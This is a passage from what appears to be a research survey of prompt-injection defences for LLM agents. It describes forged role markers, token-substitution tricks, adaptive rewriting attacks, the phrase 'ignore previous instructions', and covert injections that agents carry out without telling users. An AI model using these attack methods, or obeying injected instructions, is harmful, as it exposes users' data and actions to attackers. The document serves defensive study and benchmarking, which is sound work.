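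Qwen3-8B seems to infer from the text that a new turn has begun. It normally generates reasoning before it acts. When the researchers switched that reasoning off, success in the split condition fell from 75.3% to 35.8% while the reserved condition held steady, which widened the gap between them to about 50 percentage points.

In a further experiment, Zhan and colleagues tested how far the effect depends on the markers' vectors, the long lists of numbers that a model learns in training to represent tokens. They kept the token sequence the same and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers. On Llama-3.1, replacing them with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces gave a success rate of 58.4%. Using the vector of the single most similar ordinary token gave 98.4%, as high as with the real marker. On Qwen3-8B, neither replacement quite matched the reserved vector. The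 researchers suggest that the markers' vectors become a learned signal that instructions follow, because genuine markers appear in later training only where a turn really begins. Consistent with this, each of the three instruction-tuned models they examined favoured reserved markers more strongly than its base version, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

The gaps are smaller on *AgentDojo*, where an attack counts only if the agent completes it over several steps. Across 409 pairs of user task and attacker goal, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. Forged turns often fail there even without splitting, so there are fewer successful attacks for splitting to prevent. The effect was larger in *AgentDojo*'s travel suite, which is the most similar to the hotel agent. In a separate set of 85 travel pairs, Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's goal in 30.2%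 of the matched cases and 4.7% of the split ones. In tasks with no attack, splitting made no significant difference to utility.

### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

When Deng and colleagues split each marker into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability that the model would produce the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack depends on text shaped like a tag, not on particular tokens.

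Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement and got nearly the same result, a drop of 0.14 points. But when they let Qwen3-8B write its full response, the same split lowered the attack's actual success rate by about 54 points. They attribute the small drop to the probability being so close to 100% that the split could barely lower it. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, it fell from 95.52% to 55.72%.

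Deng and colleagues' measurement also starts the tool call for the model and then checks which tool it would name, so it presumably misses cases where the model would have reasoned first and decided not to call a tool. The later result looks more reliable, since an attacker cares about what the agent does. Still, Deng and colleagues were partly right about the model they chose, because the tag's appearance accounts for most of the attack's effect on Qwen3-8B when the tokenizer splits the tag in its own way.

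### The tokenizer option and its gap

Developers who run open-weight models can get token-level escaping by turning on an option in Hugging Face tokenizers that encodes special tokens as ordinary text. The option applies only to tokens that the model's configuration lists as special. Many configurations leave out the markers that surround tool calls and tool responses, including those that enclose the web pages a browsing agent receives.

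Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the option leaves some tool or reasoning markers open to forgery. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that 56.6% of the 256 tokenizers they audited still let a user message produce a reserved token with the option on. The figure was 84.7% for the Qwen family and zero for the models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

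To test whether attackers could exploit this gap, Zhan and colleagues built a forged block using only the markers left uncovered. The block ends the current tool response and starts a fake second one. This attack was much weaker than a forged system message, but the reserved tokens still raised its success by between 9.4 and 19.9 points on every model that had such markers.

Both groups propose essentially the same fix. The software encodes untrusted text separately, using a copy of the tokenizer without the list of reserved strings, so no text can produce a reserved token. Yang and colleagues tested 16,415 altered versions of the markers, with changed spacing, capitalization and Unicode forms. By default, 27.3% of them produced a reserved token, compared with 5.1% with the standard option and none with the separate tokenizer.

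The repair is easy to get wrong. Zhan and colleagues warn that an apparently equivalent shortcut passes tests on typical markers but drops leading spaces and deletes emoji, which would corrupt ordinary web text such as hotel reviews. The repair is not always a one-line change, because a few models keep reserved tokens in their main vocabulary and need an additional step. The software must also track which parts of the prompt came from outside.

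The older methods all damage the text. StruQ's filter, for example, deletes markers from it. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count and rewrite passages that contained markers, as an agent might have to do with a page of technical documentation. Accuracy was 59.9% with the separate tokenizer, compared with 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers and 24.1% when it replaced them with similar-looking characters. An ordinary review contains no markers, so its tokens are the same with or without the separate tokenizer.

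### Substitute spellings

An attacker who can no longer produce the reserved token may try a substitute that works nearly as well. Zhan and colleagues assumed that correct escaping was in place and tried between 115 and 133 replacement spellings on each model. Some changed the marker's letters, case or spacing. Others replaced the marker with an ordinary token that had a similar vector, an idea from earlier work on jailbreaks. They picked the best spelling on one set of cases and tested it on another.

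Escaping lowered the attacker's best success rate on Llama-3.1 from 98.0% to 52.8% when the attacker used only six simple respellings fixed in advance. The search raised it back to 92.2%. On GLM-4.5, the search reached 70.4%, compared with 72.0% without the defence. Across the four models, escaping lowered the success rate under the search by between 1.6 and 12.2 percentage points.

On every model except Qwen3-8B, the most successful spelling used an ordinary token that the model represents similarly to the reserved one, but that may look nothing like it to a person. Filters that search for suspicious brackets would miss it. The attacker needs the model's weights to find such tokens, so the search is easy for open-weight models and harder for closed ones, although Phantom succeeded with a different kind of search that used only queries.

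### Text that only looks like a turn

Correct escaping guarantees only that the model receives the hotel reviewer's forged marker as ordinary tokens. The passport request still follows the marker, and the model may treat that request as coming from the traveller.

Yang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a role marker's appearance from the effect of encoding it as a reserved token. They gave five open-weight models simple tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and hid in the text an instruction to print a certain string. The instruction succeeded in 62.4% of cases with no marker, 92.8% when it followed a forged turn written in ordinary tokens, and 99.9% when the forged turn used reserved tokens. The marker's appearance therefore added about 30 percentage points, and the reserved tokens added only about 7 more. When markers were written in ordinary tokens, deliberately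 misspelled ones worked as well as correctly spelled ones.

These figures seem to contradict the gaps of nearly 60 points that Zhan and colleagues report, even for the same Llama-3.1 model. The most likely explanation is that nothing in the first experiment signalled that the text was untrusted, so almost any attack worked. When Yang and colleagues added two sentences telling the model to treat the user's message as data, the bare instruction's success rate on Llama-3.1 dropped to 4.1%, but the forged turn with reserved tokens still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Escaping the tokens reduced that to 50.0%. Agents normally read web pages as tool output, where models are already less likely to follow instructions, so the larger gaps are probably a better guide to how much escaping helps agents. The effect still varied widely by model. With the warning, Gemma-4-31B resisted nearly every attack,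 while GPT-OSS-20B followed nearly every one with or without it.

Escaping sometimes helped the attacker. When the prompt contained no warning, escaping reserved tokens raised the success rate of forged *system* messages from 46.9% to 68.0%. The escaped request stayed inside the user's own turn, where the models were more likely to obey it. A web page would sit in a tool's turn instead, so escaping may not help the attacker in a browsing agent. In the same study, escaping cut the success rate of forged tool results from 33.1% to 7.4%.

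Newer and larger models can still be fooled by imitation role markers, even when the markers reach them only as ordinary text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, put imitation markers in tool output, followed by a request written in the style of a user. To separate successful impersonation from willingness to do the task, they also had the real user make the same request. On *AgentDojo*'s workspace tasks, Claude Opus 5 did what the attacker wanted in 29.7% of cases when the request was forged and 28.6% when it was genuine. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 47.8% and 49.8%. In a simpler test with everyday errands, such as forwarding an email, the forged request succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The researchers let the attacker insert any characters, some of which real tools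 may block.

Claude Haiku 4.5's perfect record in the Handlebars trials doesn't necessarily show that it can tell who is making a request. Rashidi's injections asked for things that look suspicious in themselves, like dropping the task or revealing a secret, so a model could refuse them without recognising where they came from. Edelman and colleagues used errands that a real user might well want done. The two studies tested different Claude models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

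Edelman and colleagues also tested which cues models use to judge where text came from. They planted either text in the style of another role or random text inside imitation markers, then asked models whether the snippet had come from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely fooled by the style but was fooled by the markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with the style than with the markers. Escaping has no effect on style, because the way a user asks for something contains no string for software to look for.

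The software always tracks which text came from a tool, and the researchers use this for a different defence. They trained a simple classifier to read, from the model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. If the model treats part of a web page as the user's words, the software can raise an alarm. The classifier caught nearly all the forged turns in their tests, with few false alarms. But it can't detect an injection that doesn't pose as another role. The original passport request, a notice from the booking system in the middle of a guest review, may be one of those.

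## How much does telling the model to ignore embedded instructions help?

Escaping doesn't change the wording of the passport request, so a developer needs another way to keep the agent from acting on it. The easiest one to try is telling the model not to, which takes a few sentences in the prompt, needs no training or second model, and can be used with both closed and open models. Against fixed attacks, such instructions cut attack success by three quarters in one recent study but did almost nothing for some models in another.

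### Rules, reminders and repeated tasks

A system rule comes at the start of the prompt, before the agent has opened any page. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, tested one that tells the agent to follow only the user's direct requests and to disregard any instruction inside tool output, even if it imitates a chat template. Such a rule works only if the model gives the system prompt more weight than the page, recognises which text came from the page, and still applies the rule after the agent has opened twenty pages.

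In one of the defences that *INFUSE* compares, the software adds two short sentences after each web page or other observation, telling the model to follow only its original task and to ignore any instructions in the output above. This reminder is always the last thing the model reads before acting, so the model doesn't have to rely on a rule from much earlier in a long history. The defence assumes that recent text influences the model more than older text.

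Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. In the version that *RAISED* (2026) describes, the software follows each tool response with a new user message that asks the model to remember its task and then restates it. In the earlier notation, where *u* is the traveller's request and each *o* is a page, the model has before it

*s*, *u*, *o*₁, *u*, *a*₁, *o*₂, *u*, *a*₂, …, *o*ₜ, *u*

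The prompt gets longer with every page, though a request of forty words adds little to a web page of several thousand.

Sandwiching restates the user's task and need not mention attacks. Nasr and colleagues explain that it assumes attackers succeed by distracting the model from this task, and that a reminder will bring the model back to it. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on agents for professional work, adds that the model must still attribute the injection to the retrieved text rather than the user.

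The passport request is hard for sandwiching to stop because it is presented as a step in the traveller's task. If the model treats it as one, a reminder to reserve the room is another reason to send the passport number. *INFUSE* found similar behaviour in GPT-5, which often treated injected instructions as prerequisites for the user's task and carried them out alongside the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

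Rules can also make an agent less useful. An agent that followed the system rule strictly would ignore the hotel's late-arrival note as well as the passport request.

### Spotlighting

Spotlighting pairs a rule with a mark on the untrusted text. The examples below apply each of its three forms to a harmless line from the hotel review, "The breakfast was good."

| Form | What the model reads | What the prompt has to explain |
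|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | «The breakfast was good.» | Everything between the two marks is data |
| Datamarking | The^breakfast^was^good. | Text with this mark between its words is data |
| Encoding | VGhlIGJyZWFrZmFzdCB3YXMgZ29vZC4= | Text in this code is data, to be decoded before use |

The passport request in the same review gets the same treatment. In all three cases the model can still recover its full wording.

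Delimiting changes the text least, but an attacker can forge a fixed delimiter, as Willison did. *MetaPI* (2026), a method for building injection benchmarks, therefore uses a random delimiter for each run. This prevents only the forgery, so the model can still read the passport request between two genuine delimiters and obey it.

Datamarking inserts a marker between all the words of the page, so an attacker has no boundary to forge. The model can recognise any fragment as data without finding a delimiter that may be thousands of tokens away.

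Base64 encoding, the last line of the table, goes further. Base64 is a standard way of writing any data in letters, digits and a few symbols. A forged role marker or fake notice is unrecognisable until the model decodes it, and by then the encoding has given the model a strong signal that the text is data.

The drawback of encoding is that the model has to decode the page correctly before it can do anything else. A weaker model may make decoding mistakes and get the price or the cancellation date wrong even when nobody is attacking. Hines and colleagues advised using encoding only with the most capable models. *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on agent memory, mentions a later variant called Mixture-of-Encodings, which applies several encodings to outside text.

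Encoding or marking untrusted text is harder in a browsing agent. If the agent works from an accessibility tree, encoding the whole tree also encodes the button labels, so the agent must decode "Reserve" before it can press that button. If it works from screenshots, there are no characters to mark.

Hines and colleagues reported in 2024 that spotlighting reduced attack success on GPT models from above 50% to below 2%, but they tested fixed attacks on models that are now old. Later evaluations of spotlighting mostly use delimiting, including those in *MetaPI* and *RAISED* and the AgentDojo version described earlier. A poor result for "spotlighting" therefore usually doesn't show how well datamarking or encoding works.

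All three forms tell the model only where text came from. On the hotel page, the price, the late-arrival note and the passport request all came from the same tool, so the marks don't distinguish between them. *PARSE* argues that the marks also give no signal when an injection imitates the document around it. Marking only the reviews would be more informative, but would require identifying which parts of the page are reviews.

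### Secret tags and a filtered answer

One weakness of telling the model to ignore embedded instructions is that an attacker can give it the same kind of command. If the defender writes "ignore additional instructions" and the attacker writes "ignore previous instructions", the model has to choose between them. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024; not the Wang who led the survey cited earlier) tries to avoid this problem by letting the model answer every instruction it finds, but requiring it to sort the answers. Ordinary software then discards the ones the user didn't ask for.

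For each query, the software generates five tags with HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a code that nobody can predict without the key. The tags separately enclose:

- the user's instruction
- the outside text
- the model's reasoning
- the authorised response, meaning the answer to the user
- the unauthorised response, meaning anything else

The prompt explains this policy and gives worked examples, some with an injection and some without. After the model replies, a simple program passes on only the text inside the authorised response's tag.

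On the hotel page, the model would put its answer to the traveller inside the authorised tag and any answer to the passport request inside the unauthorised one. The reviewer doesn't know the authorised tag, so he can't write it, but he can ask the model to put its answer to him wherever the authorised answer goes.

Wang and colleagues tested FATH on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, using 100 ordinary text instructions for each of three attacker goals: printing a web address, answering an unrelated question, and doing an unrelated classification task. On Llama-3-8B, their strongest fixed attack succeeded in 60% to 98% of cases without a defence, depending on the goal, and in 0% to 4% with FATH. On GPT-3.5, it succeeded in 61% to 84% of cases without a defence and in none with FATH. The success rate also fell to zero on both models in 510 *InjecAgent* cases in which the attacker wants a harmful tool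 call.

The FATH paper also tests a handwritten adaptive attack that imitates the tags and asks the model to put the injected answer in the authorised section. It succeeded in 26% to 34% of the text cases on Llama-3-8B and in none on GPT-3.5. Another attack used Llama-3-8B's weights to optimise the injected text. FATH reduced its success rate from 70% to zero, but the attacker's only goal was to make the model print one fixed word.

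In one test, removing the sorting policy weakened the defence more than removing the secrecy of the tags. On GPT-3.5, the adaptive attack succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases without the policy, compared with 6% to 18% without secret tags.

FATH made ordinary answers worse. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge on a scale of 1 to 10, gave Llama-3-8B's answers 8.31 without the defence and 6.73 with it. The scores for GPT-3.5's own answers fell from 7.94 to 6.91. Wang and colleagues suggest that the program discards reasoning the judge would have rewarded. Developers also have to write a new prompt for each application, and the tests supplied the outside text directly instead of running real tools. An agent that reads thirty pages has to separate authorised instructions from embedded ones correctly at every step. Filtering answers also wouldn't stop a review from misleading the agent about which hotel is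 best, because the agent's recommendation would be inside the authorised tag.

### A comparison from 2024

An early side-by-side test favoured sandwiching. In *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) planted instructions in 2,000 retrieved passages and asked three small open-weight models questions about the passages. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained the answer to the planted instruction.

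Against an attack that combined several known tricks, repeating the question after the passage lowered its success rate from 86% to 21% on Llama-3-8B and from 100% to 35% on Qwen2-7B. The alternatives (a warning about malicious users, a reminder placed before the passage, delimiters, and datamarking) all left the rate at 100% on Qwen2-7B and between 51% and 78% on Llama-3-8B.

Sandwiching slightly raised the models' accuracy on clean passages. Chen and colleagues suspect that it did better because it comes at the end of the prompt. Their own defences also go at the end, and they borrow the attackers' methods. One adds a fake assistant turn that reports an injection and a fake user turn that confirms the original question. This reduced the attack success rate to 0.1% or less on all three models.

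These were small models answering one question about one passage. The planted instructions were mostly harmless, so the models were unlikely to refuse them. The ranking was also less clear on a larger model. In a separate test where the attack was in the user's own input, GPT-4o followed the combined attack in 38% of cases with sandwiching and 43% with the warning.

### Hardening, delimiters, rewriting and filters compared

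*INFUSE* is a more demanding test because its agents do long jobs with real consequences. They fix bugs, sort files and set up servers by typing commands into a terminal on an isolated computer. The injections are placed in files, settings and program output, and include instructions to open a project's files to every user or add an attacker's key to the list of those allowed to log in. The agents do not browse the web, so the results apply to the hotel case only by analogy.

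The comparison of defences uses 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, chosen because agents without a defence were most vulnerable there. It covers five models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-4B) and 5,130 runs:

- Instructional hardening encloses the task in brackets, tells the model to follow only the bracketed text, and repeats a reminder after every observation.
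- Delimiter isolation wraps each observation in markers that name its source, such as a file, and adds a sentence against following instructions from untrusted data.
- Input transformation has the same model rewrite each observation as neutral information before it acts.
- Two guardrail models, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, check each observation and replace it with a placeholder if they judge it malicious.

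| Defence | Mean attack success rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | – |
| Instructional hardening | 14.3% | −43.9 |
| Delimiter isolation | 25.7% | −32.5 |
| Input transformation | 41.9% | −16.3 |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% | −14.4 |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% | −14.2 |

Hardening helped most on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where it cut the attack success rate by 68.6 percentage points. With hardening, the rate on Qwen3-4B was only 1.4%. Delimiters lowered the rate on every model, but rewriting raised it slightly on two, by 2.5 points on GPT-4o mini and 4.9 on Qwen2.5-14B.

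The effect on utility depended on the model. Hardening raised the share of tasks completed by 42.4 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 on GPT-4o mini, presumably because an agent that ignores an injection continues with its task. On Gemma-3-12B, hardening lowered the share by 16.9 points and delimiters lowered it by 18.3. A developer who chose hardening for its average effect could therefore end up with an agent that completes fewer tasks.

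The table compares combinations of measures, so it is hard to tell which measure produced a given result. Hardening combines an opening rule, a reminder and brackets around the task. Delimiter isolation, which *INFUSE* calls purely structural, also adds a sentence after every observation telling the model not to obey the data. Both successful defences therefore repeat a warning at each step, and no condition tests the markers without the warning or the opening rule without the reminder. The 11-point gap between them can't be read as the difference between giving the model instructions and using markers.

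Some of the numbers are less reliable than they look. For four of the five models, the researchers ran hardening, delimiters and rewriting on only seven of the ten tasks, so the conditions do not cover exactly the same cases. GPT-4o mini, one of the tested models, also judged whether attacks had succeeded, and it missed 24 of the 60 runs that people had labelled as compromised. That sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the miss rate elsewhere is probably lower, but the true success rates may be somewhat higher than the table shows. The order of the defences would change only if the judge missed more attacks under some defences than others.

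The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. When the researchers replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and no added defence, only 22.4% worked again. A rate of 14.3% in one agent's software therefore does not predict the rate in another's.

### The same ideas on AgentDojo

Lee and colleagues tested a system rule, delimiters and a repeated task separately, which makes their results easier to interpret. They used all 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal in their version of *AgentDojo*, on four models. The table gives attack success rates for two of their five attacks. "Important message" is an existing attack disguised as an urgent note from the user. ICoA, their own attack, is disguised as a follow-up from the user and includes an instruction to return to the original task afterwards.

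| Attack | Model | No defence | Rule | Delimiters | Repeated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important message | Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 14.4% | 38.2% | 34.3% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 24.3% | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 19.6% | 14.7% | 19.3% | 8.8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 28.7% | 47.7% | 36.1% |
| ICoA | Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 56.9% | 56.3% | 41.3% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 31.6% | 37.1% | 16.9% |
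| | GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 18.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 31.0% | 47.8% | 35.6% |

Delimiters gave almost no protection against either attack, and the rates on Llama-3.3-70B were slightly higher with them than without. The rule helped on Gemini 2.5 Flash but hardly at all on Llama-3.3-70B. Repeating the task lowered the rate in every row, by about half or more on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini, but by much less on the other two models.

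Repeating the user's task worked best against forged turns. It reduced the success rate of ChatInject, the attack from the previous section that imitates role markers, from 32.1% to 3.0% on Llama-3.3-70B and from 17.1% to 1.8% on Qwen3-235B. This fits the assumption behind sandwiching, since a forged turn in the user's voice replaces the user's task and restating the task undoes the replacement. "Important message", ICoA and the passport request have the agent do something extra and then carry on, so the restated task doesn't contradict them.

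Repeating the user's task may also make the attacks that still succeed harder to notice. Lee and colleagues call a successful attack covert if the agent's final reply to the user gives no sign of it. On GPT-4o mini, repeating the task cut ICoA's overall success rate from 38.5% to 18.2%, but covert successes fell only from 17.9% to 15.6% of all cases. The covert share of successful attacks therefore rose from about half to six in seven. Lee and colleagues found that agents tend to report whatever they did last, and that covert attacks usually end with the agent back at work on the user's task. A prompt that sends the agent back to that task probably also helps hide the attack.

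The system rule had the opposite effect on Qwen3-235B. ICoA succeeded about as often with the rule as without it, but the agent more often told the user what it had done, so covert successes fell from 36.0% to 21.0% of all cases.

The study gives no utility figures for the defended agents, so it can't show how much any of these prompts reduced the agents' ability to do their tasks. It also reverses part of *INFUSE*'s ranking of defences. A classifier trained to detect injections kept the success rate of "Important message" between 5% and 8% on all four models, better than any of the three prompts, whereas the guardrail models in *INFUSE* did worse than both prompt defences. This may be because *INFUSE* used general safety classifiers made for chat. A filter that blocks a lot of text can also block text the agent needs.

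### Why delimiters helped in one study and not the other

Delimiters lowered attack success by 32.5 points on average in *INFUSE* but had a negligible effect on the strongest attacks in *AgentDojo*. The attacks, the tasks and most of the models differ, so several explanations are possible. The most likely is the placement of the accompanying rule. Lee and colleagues put it in the system prompt, before any tool output, while *INFUSE* repeats it after every observation.

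The other results mostly agree with this. In the 2024 comparison, the defences at the end of the prompt worked, while a reminder before the passage did little. On *AgentDojo*, repeating the task after the tool output helped more consistently than giving the rule before it, but the early rule did better against "Important message" on Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these studies moved the same sentence from the start of the prompt to the end, which would be a simple way to show whether the position or the wording is responsible.

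For a developer who can only change the prompt, the sensible choice at present is to put a rule at the start, add a short reminder after each page, and test the prompt on the model that will be deployed. Averages across models are a poor guide, as Gemma-3-12B's loss of utility shows.

### What a fixed attack can show

Testing two wordings against the same fixed attack is a fair way to compare them. It can also expose a defence that fails even when the attacker makes no effort to get around it, as delimiters mostly did on *AgentDojo*. The same test can show a defence's drawbacks and whether a model update has broken a prompt that used to work.

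Testing the defence against one attack text can't show how it will do against another, even one that differs only slightly. On Qwen3-235B, the system rule cut the success rate of "Important message" from 37.6% to 14.4% but didn't change ICoA's, although both attacks are short notes that claim to come from the user. A tester who tried only one of them would have concluded either that the rule stops more than half of all attacks or that it is useless, depending on which one they chose.

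The two plainest attacks in the same study succeeded in under 10% of cases on every model even with no defence, so a low success rate for them is little evidence that the added prompt helped. Attackers can also try more than five texts. Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and sandwiching and measured success rates as low as 1% with *AgentDojo*'s fixed attacks, but above 95% when a search program could rewrite the injection.

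## Can instructions be removed from tool output before the agent reads it?

A prompt rule leaves the passport request on the page and relies on the agent to ignore it. Sanitising tries to remove the request before the agent reads the page. The rewriter in *INFUSE* did this poorly, but the reported attack success rates for three other designs are near zero against fixed attacks. One removes text unrelated to the user's task, one removes text addressed to an AI, and one removes everything the agent didn't ask for.

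### Rewriting the output with a second model

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, place a second model between the agent and its tools. They call it a Tool-Output Firewall, or Sanitizer, and it works in five steps:

1. The agent calls a tool, and the software holds back the result.
2. The software sends the result to the second model, along with the user's original request.
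3. The prompt asks that model to remove any injection that wants the agent to do something unrelated to the request, and to keep the rest in its original format.
4. The model returns a short explanation, a verdict on whether the output was safe, and the cleaned output.
5. The agent receives only the cleaned output.

After the Sanitizer removes the instructions, the agent can carry on with its task, which it often can't do when a detector blocks the whole result. The researchers added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, which tests agents in long conversations with users. A trained detector stopped every attack on GPT-4o, but the agent completed only 6.9% of ordinary tasks. The Sanitizer also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 59.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 51.7% without a defence. On *InjecAgent*'s more forceful attacks, the Sanitizer cut the success rate against Llama-3.3-70B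 from 93.0% to 1.1%.

The Sanitizer also stopped every attack on GPT-4o in *AgentDojo*, but it reduced utility. Without attacks, the agent completed 83.0% of tasks with no defence and 74.1% with the Sanitizer, though the paper's more detailed results put the latter figure at 67.7%. Utility fell only from 75.0% to 70.0% in the travel suite, but from 92.1% to 60.3% in the Slack suite. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse, and attributed seven to the agent's own mistakes and two to the Sanitizer's deletions. The extra model calls also made tasks without attacks take about three times as long.

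The same paper tests a Minimizer, which removes unnecessary personal data from the agent's tool calls before they are sent. When an agent asked for the prices of four hotels, the Minimizer replaced their names with those of four famous hotels in Paris and London, which shows another risk of letting a model edit data.

### Deleting only text addressed to an AI

The Sanitizer has to determine whether an instruction fits the user's task. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by deleting every instruction addressed to an AI, harmful or not, on the principle that data shouldn't contain commands. For example, it would keep a request in an email for the human recipient to post an application form, but delete a request for the recipient's AI assistant to forward bank statements.

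The researchers had GPT-4 mark instructions directed at an AI in 4,000 harmless examples of tool use and instruction-following. They then trained a small model, with 279 million parameters, to label each token as part of such an instruction or not. When the agent calls a tool, the software deletes the labelled tokens from the output and passes on the rest. A later version, CommandSans\*, was also trained on about 5,400 artificial tool outputs with malicious prompts planted in them.

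On *AgentDojo* with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a defence, 5.8% with CommandSans and 3.5% with CommandSans\*. The rate was 21.9% with a similar tagger that the researchers trained to recognise malicious prompts. This supports their choice to detect instructions rather than malicious prompts, although the taggers' training data also differed.

Adding attacks to the training data did not help on BIPIA, another benchmark, which hides instructions in emails, tables, news and code. CommandSans cut the attack success rate there from 57.1% to 13.8%, but CommandSans\* cut it only to 26.5%. Neither made much difference on questions about code, where the tagger removed the instruction but left the malicious code that came with it.

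The results are also worse on *AgentDojo*'s travel suite, the part most like the hotel case. With GPT-4o, 11.4% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 22.1% with CommandSans and 11.4% with CommandSans\*. Under attack, the agent also completed fewer of the users' tasks with either version than with no defence. Both versions lowered the suite's attack success rate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the problem may be specific to GPT-4o.

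### Extracting only what the task needs

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defence that gives the agent only the data it needs from a tool, which is usually much less than the tool returns. Before the call, the ParseData module prompts a model to specify the data it expects, the format, and any limits on the values. For example, an age should be a number between 0 and 120. After the call, a model extracts only the data that meets this description.

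On the hotel page, the agent might expect a price in euros, a cancellation deadline, and room availability for the two nights. ParseData would return those values and discard the reviews, including the passport request. But the traveller asked for a *quiet* hotel, and the reviews are probably the best source of information about noise. If the agent asks what guests said about noise, the answer is free text, which could include the passport request.

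For long passages of this kind, Yu and colleagues add a module called CheckTool, which gives the text to a model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. Reading a review shouldn't make the model send a message, so an attempt to send one suggests an injection. The software can then reject the text or have a model delete the part that prompted the call.

The table compares the designs on *AgentDojo*, using results for the "important message" attack. The utility figures are for runs with no attack.

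| Defence | Agent's model | ASR without | ASR with | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | GPT-4o | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| CommandSans\* | GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | GPT-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
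| | Llama-3.1-70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

The two undefended GPT-4o rows differ considerably, so the test conditions were evidently different, and each defence is best compared with its own baseline. Parsing reduced utility the most. With both modules, Qwen3-32B completed little more than half as many tasks as it did without them. ParseData alone kept its utility at 63.9%, or 72.2% when the parser could see the whole conversation. CheckTool alone lowered it to 42.3%, because the model often misclassified ordinary data as something that would trigger a tool call.

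To express the trade-off in one number, Yu and colleagues divide the attack success rate by utility under attack:

Risk = ASR / UA

This ratio is the number of successful attacks per completed task. When almost no attacks succeed, it stays close to zero even if the agent fails most of its tasks. It therefore makes parsing look better than it would to a user who needs the task done, such as a traveller booking a room.

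### Weak benchmarks and a stronger attack

Bhagwatkar and colleagues take their near-perfect scores partly as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy. They also found flaws in the benchmarks' scoring.

In *AgentDojo*, some injections overwrite information the agent needs. One replaces the amount and account number on a bill, so the agent can't pay it even if it ignores the attack. One of its checks also fails the agent if the right person received the right message plus an extra one. Correcting such faults raised GPT-4o's utility under attack, with no defence, from 60.9% to 72.2%.

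Agent Security Bench has a more serious problem. It inserts the attacker's tool into the agent's plan and then counts the use of that tool as a successful attack. When the researchers let GPT-4o choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.3%. On Llama-3.3-70B it fell only from 62.6% to 52.9%, so this flaw doesn't explain every successful attack. The benchmark also gives a full utility score to an agent that calls every tool. Some of CommandSans's best figures, estimated attack success rates of 0% to 1.25%, come from this benchmark.

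The researchers advise against using InjecAgent, which doesn't measure utility, or Agent Security Bench. They recommend their corrected version of AgentDojo, with the Sanitizer as a simple baseline, but say that every benchmark needs stronger attacks that adapt to the defence.

They built one with three stages, moving to the next only when an attack fails:

- Stage 1 uses an existing *AgentDojo* attack.
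- Stage 2 tries seven templates that present the request as harmless or trusted information, sometimes beside an obvious fake injection meant to draw the cleaner's attention.
- Stage 3 has a model rewrite the attack up to ten times, using a description of the defence and its responses to earlier attempts.

On the Slack suite, this attack succeeded against the Sanitizer in 30.0% of cases. Stage 1 contributed nothing, Stage 2 contributed 12.5 percentage points and Stage 3 another 17.5. The attack succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor, which has a model identify suspicious passages and then deletes matching text.

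Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the Sanitizer is the more robust of the two and that beating it takes a much more capable attacker. The comparison with PromptArmor supports the first point. The second is less convincing, because the seven templates in Stage 2 were enough to break a perfect score without any rewriting in response to the defence. The paper's claim of "perfect security" therefore holds only for the benchmarks' original attacks. (Detectors that block a page instead of cleaning it face adaptive attackers too.)

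### Why a fixed format is not enough

ParseData and the Sanitizer both produce structured results. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested how much protection comes from the structure, separately from the effect of keeping the acting agent away from the original text. It used JSON, a standard format for writing data as named fields.

They used emails from a public contest in which people tried to trick an assistant into sending unauthorised messages. From 22,899 different attacks, they kept the 649 that succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5-mini. They then tried these against three defended versions:

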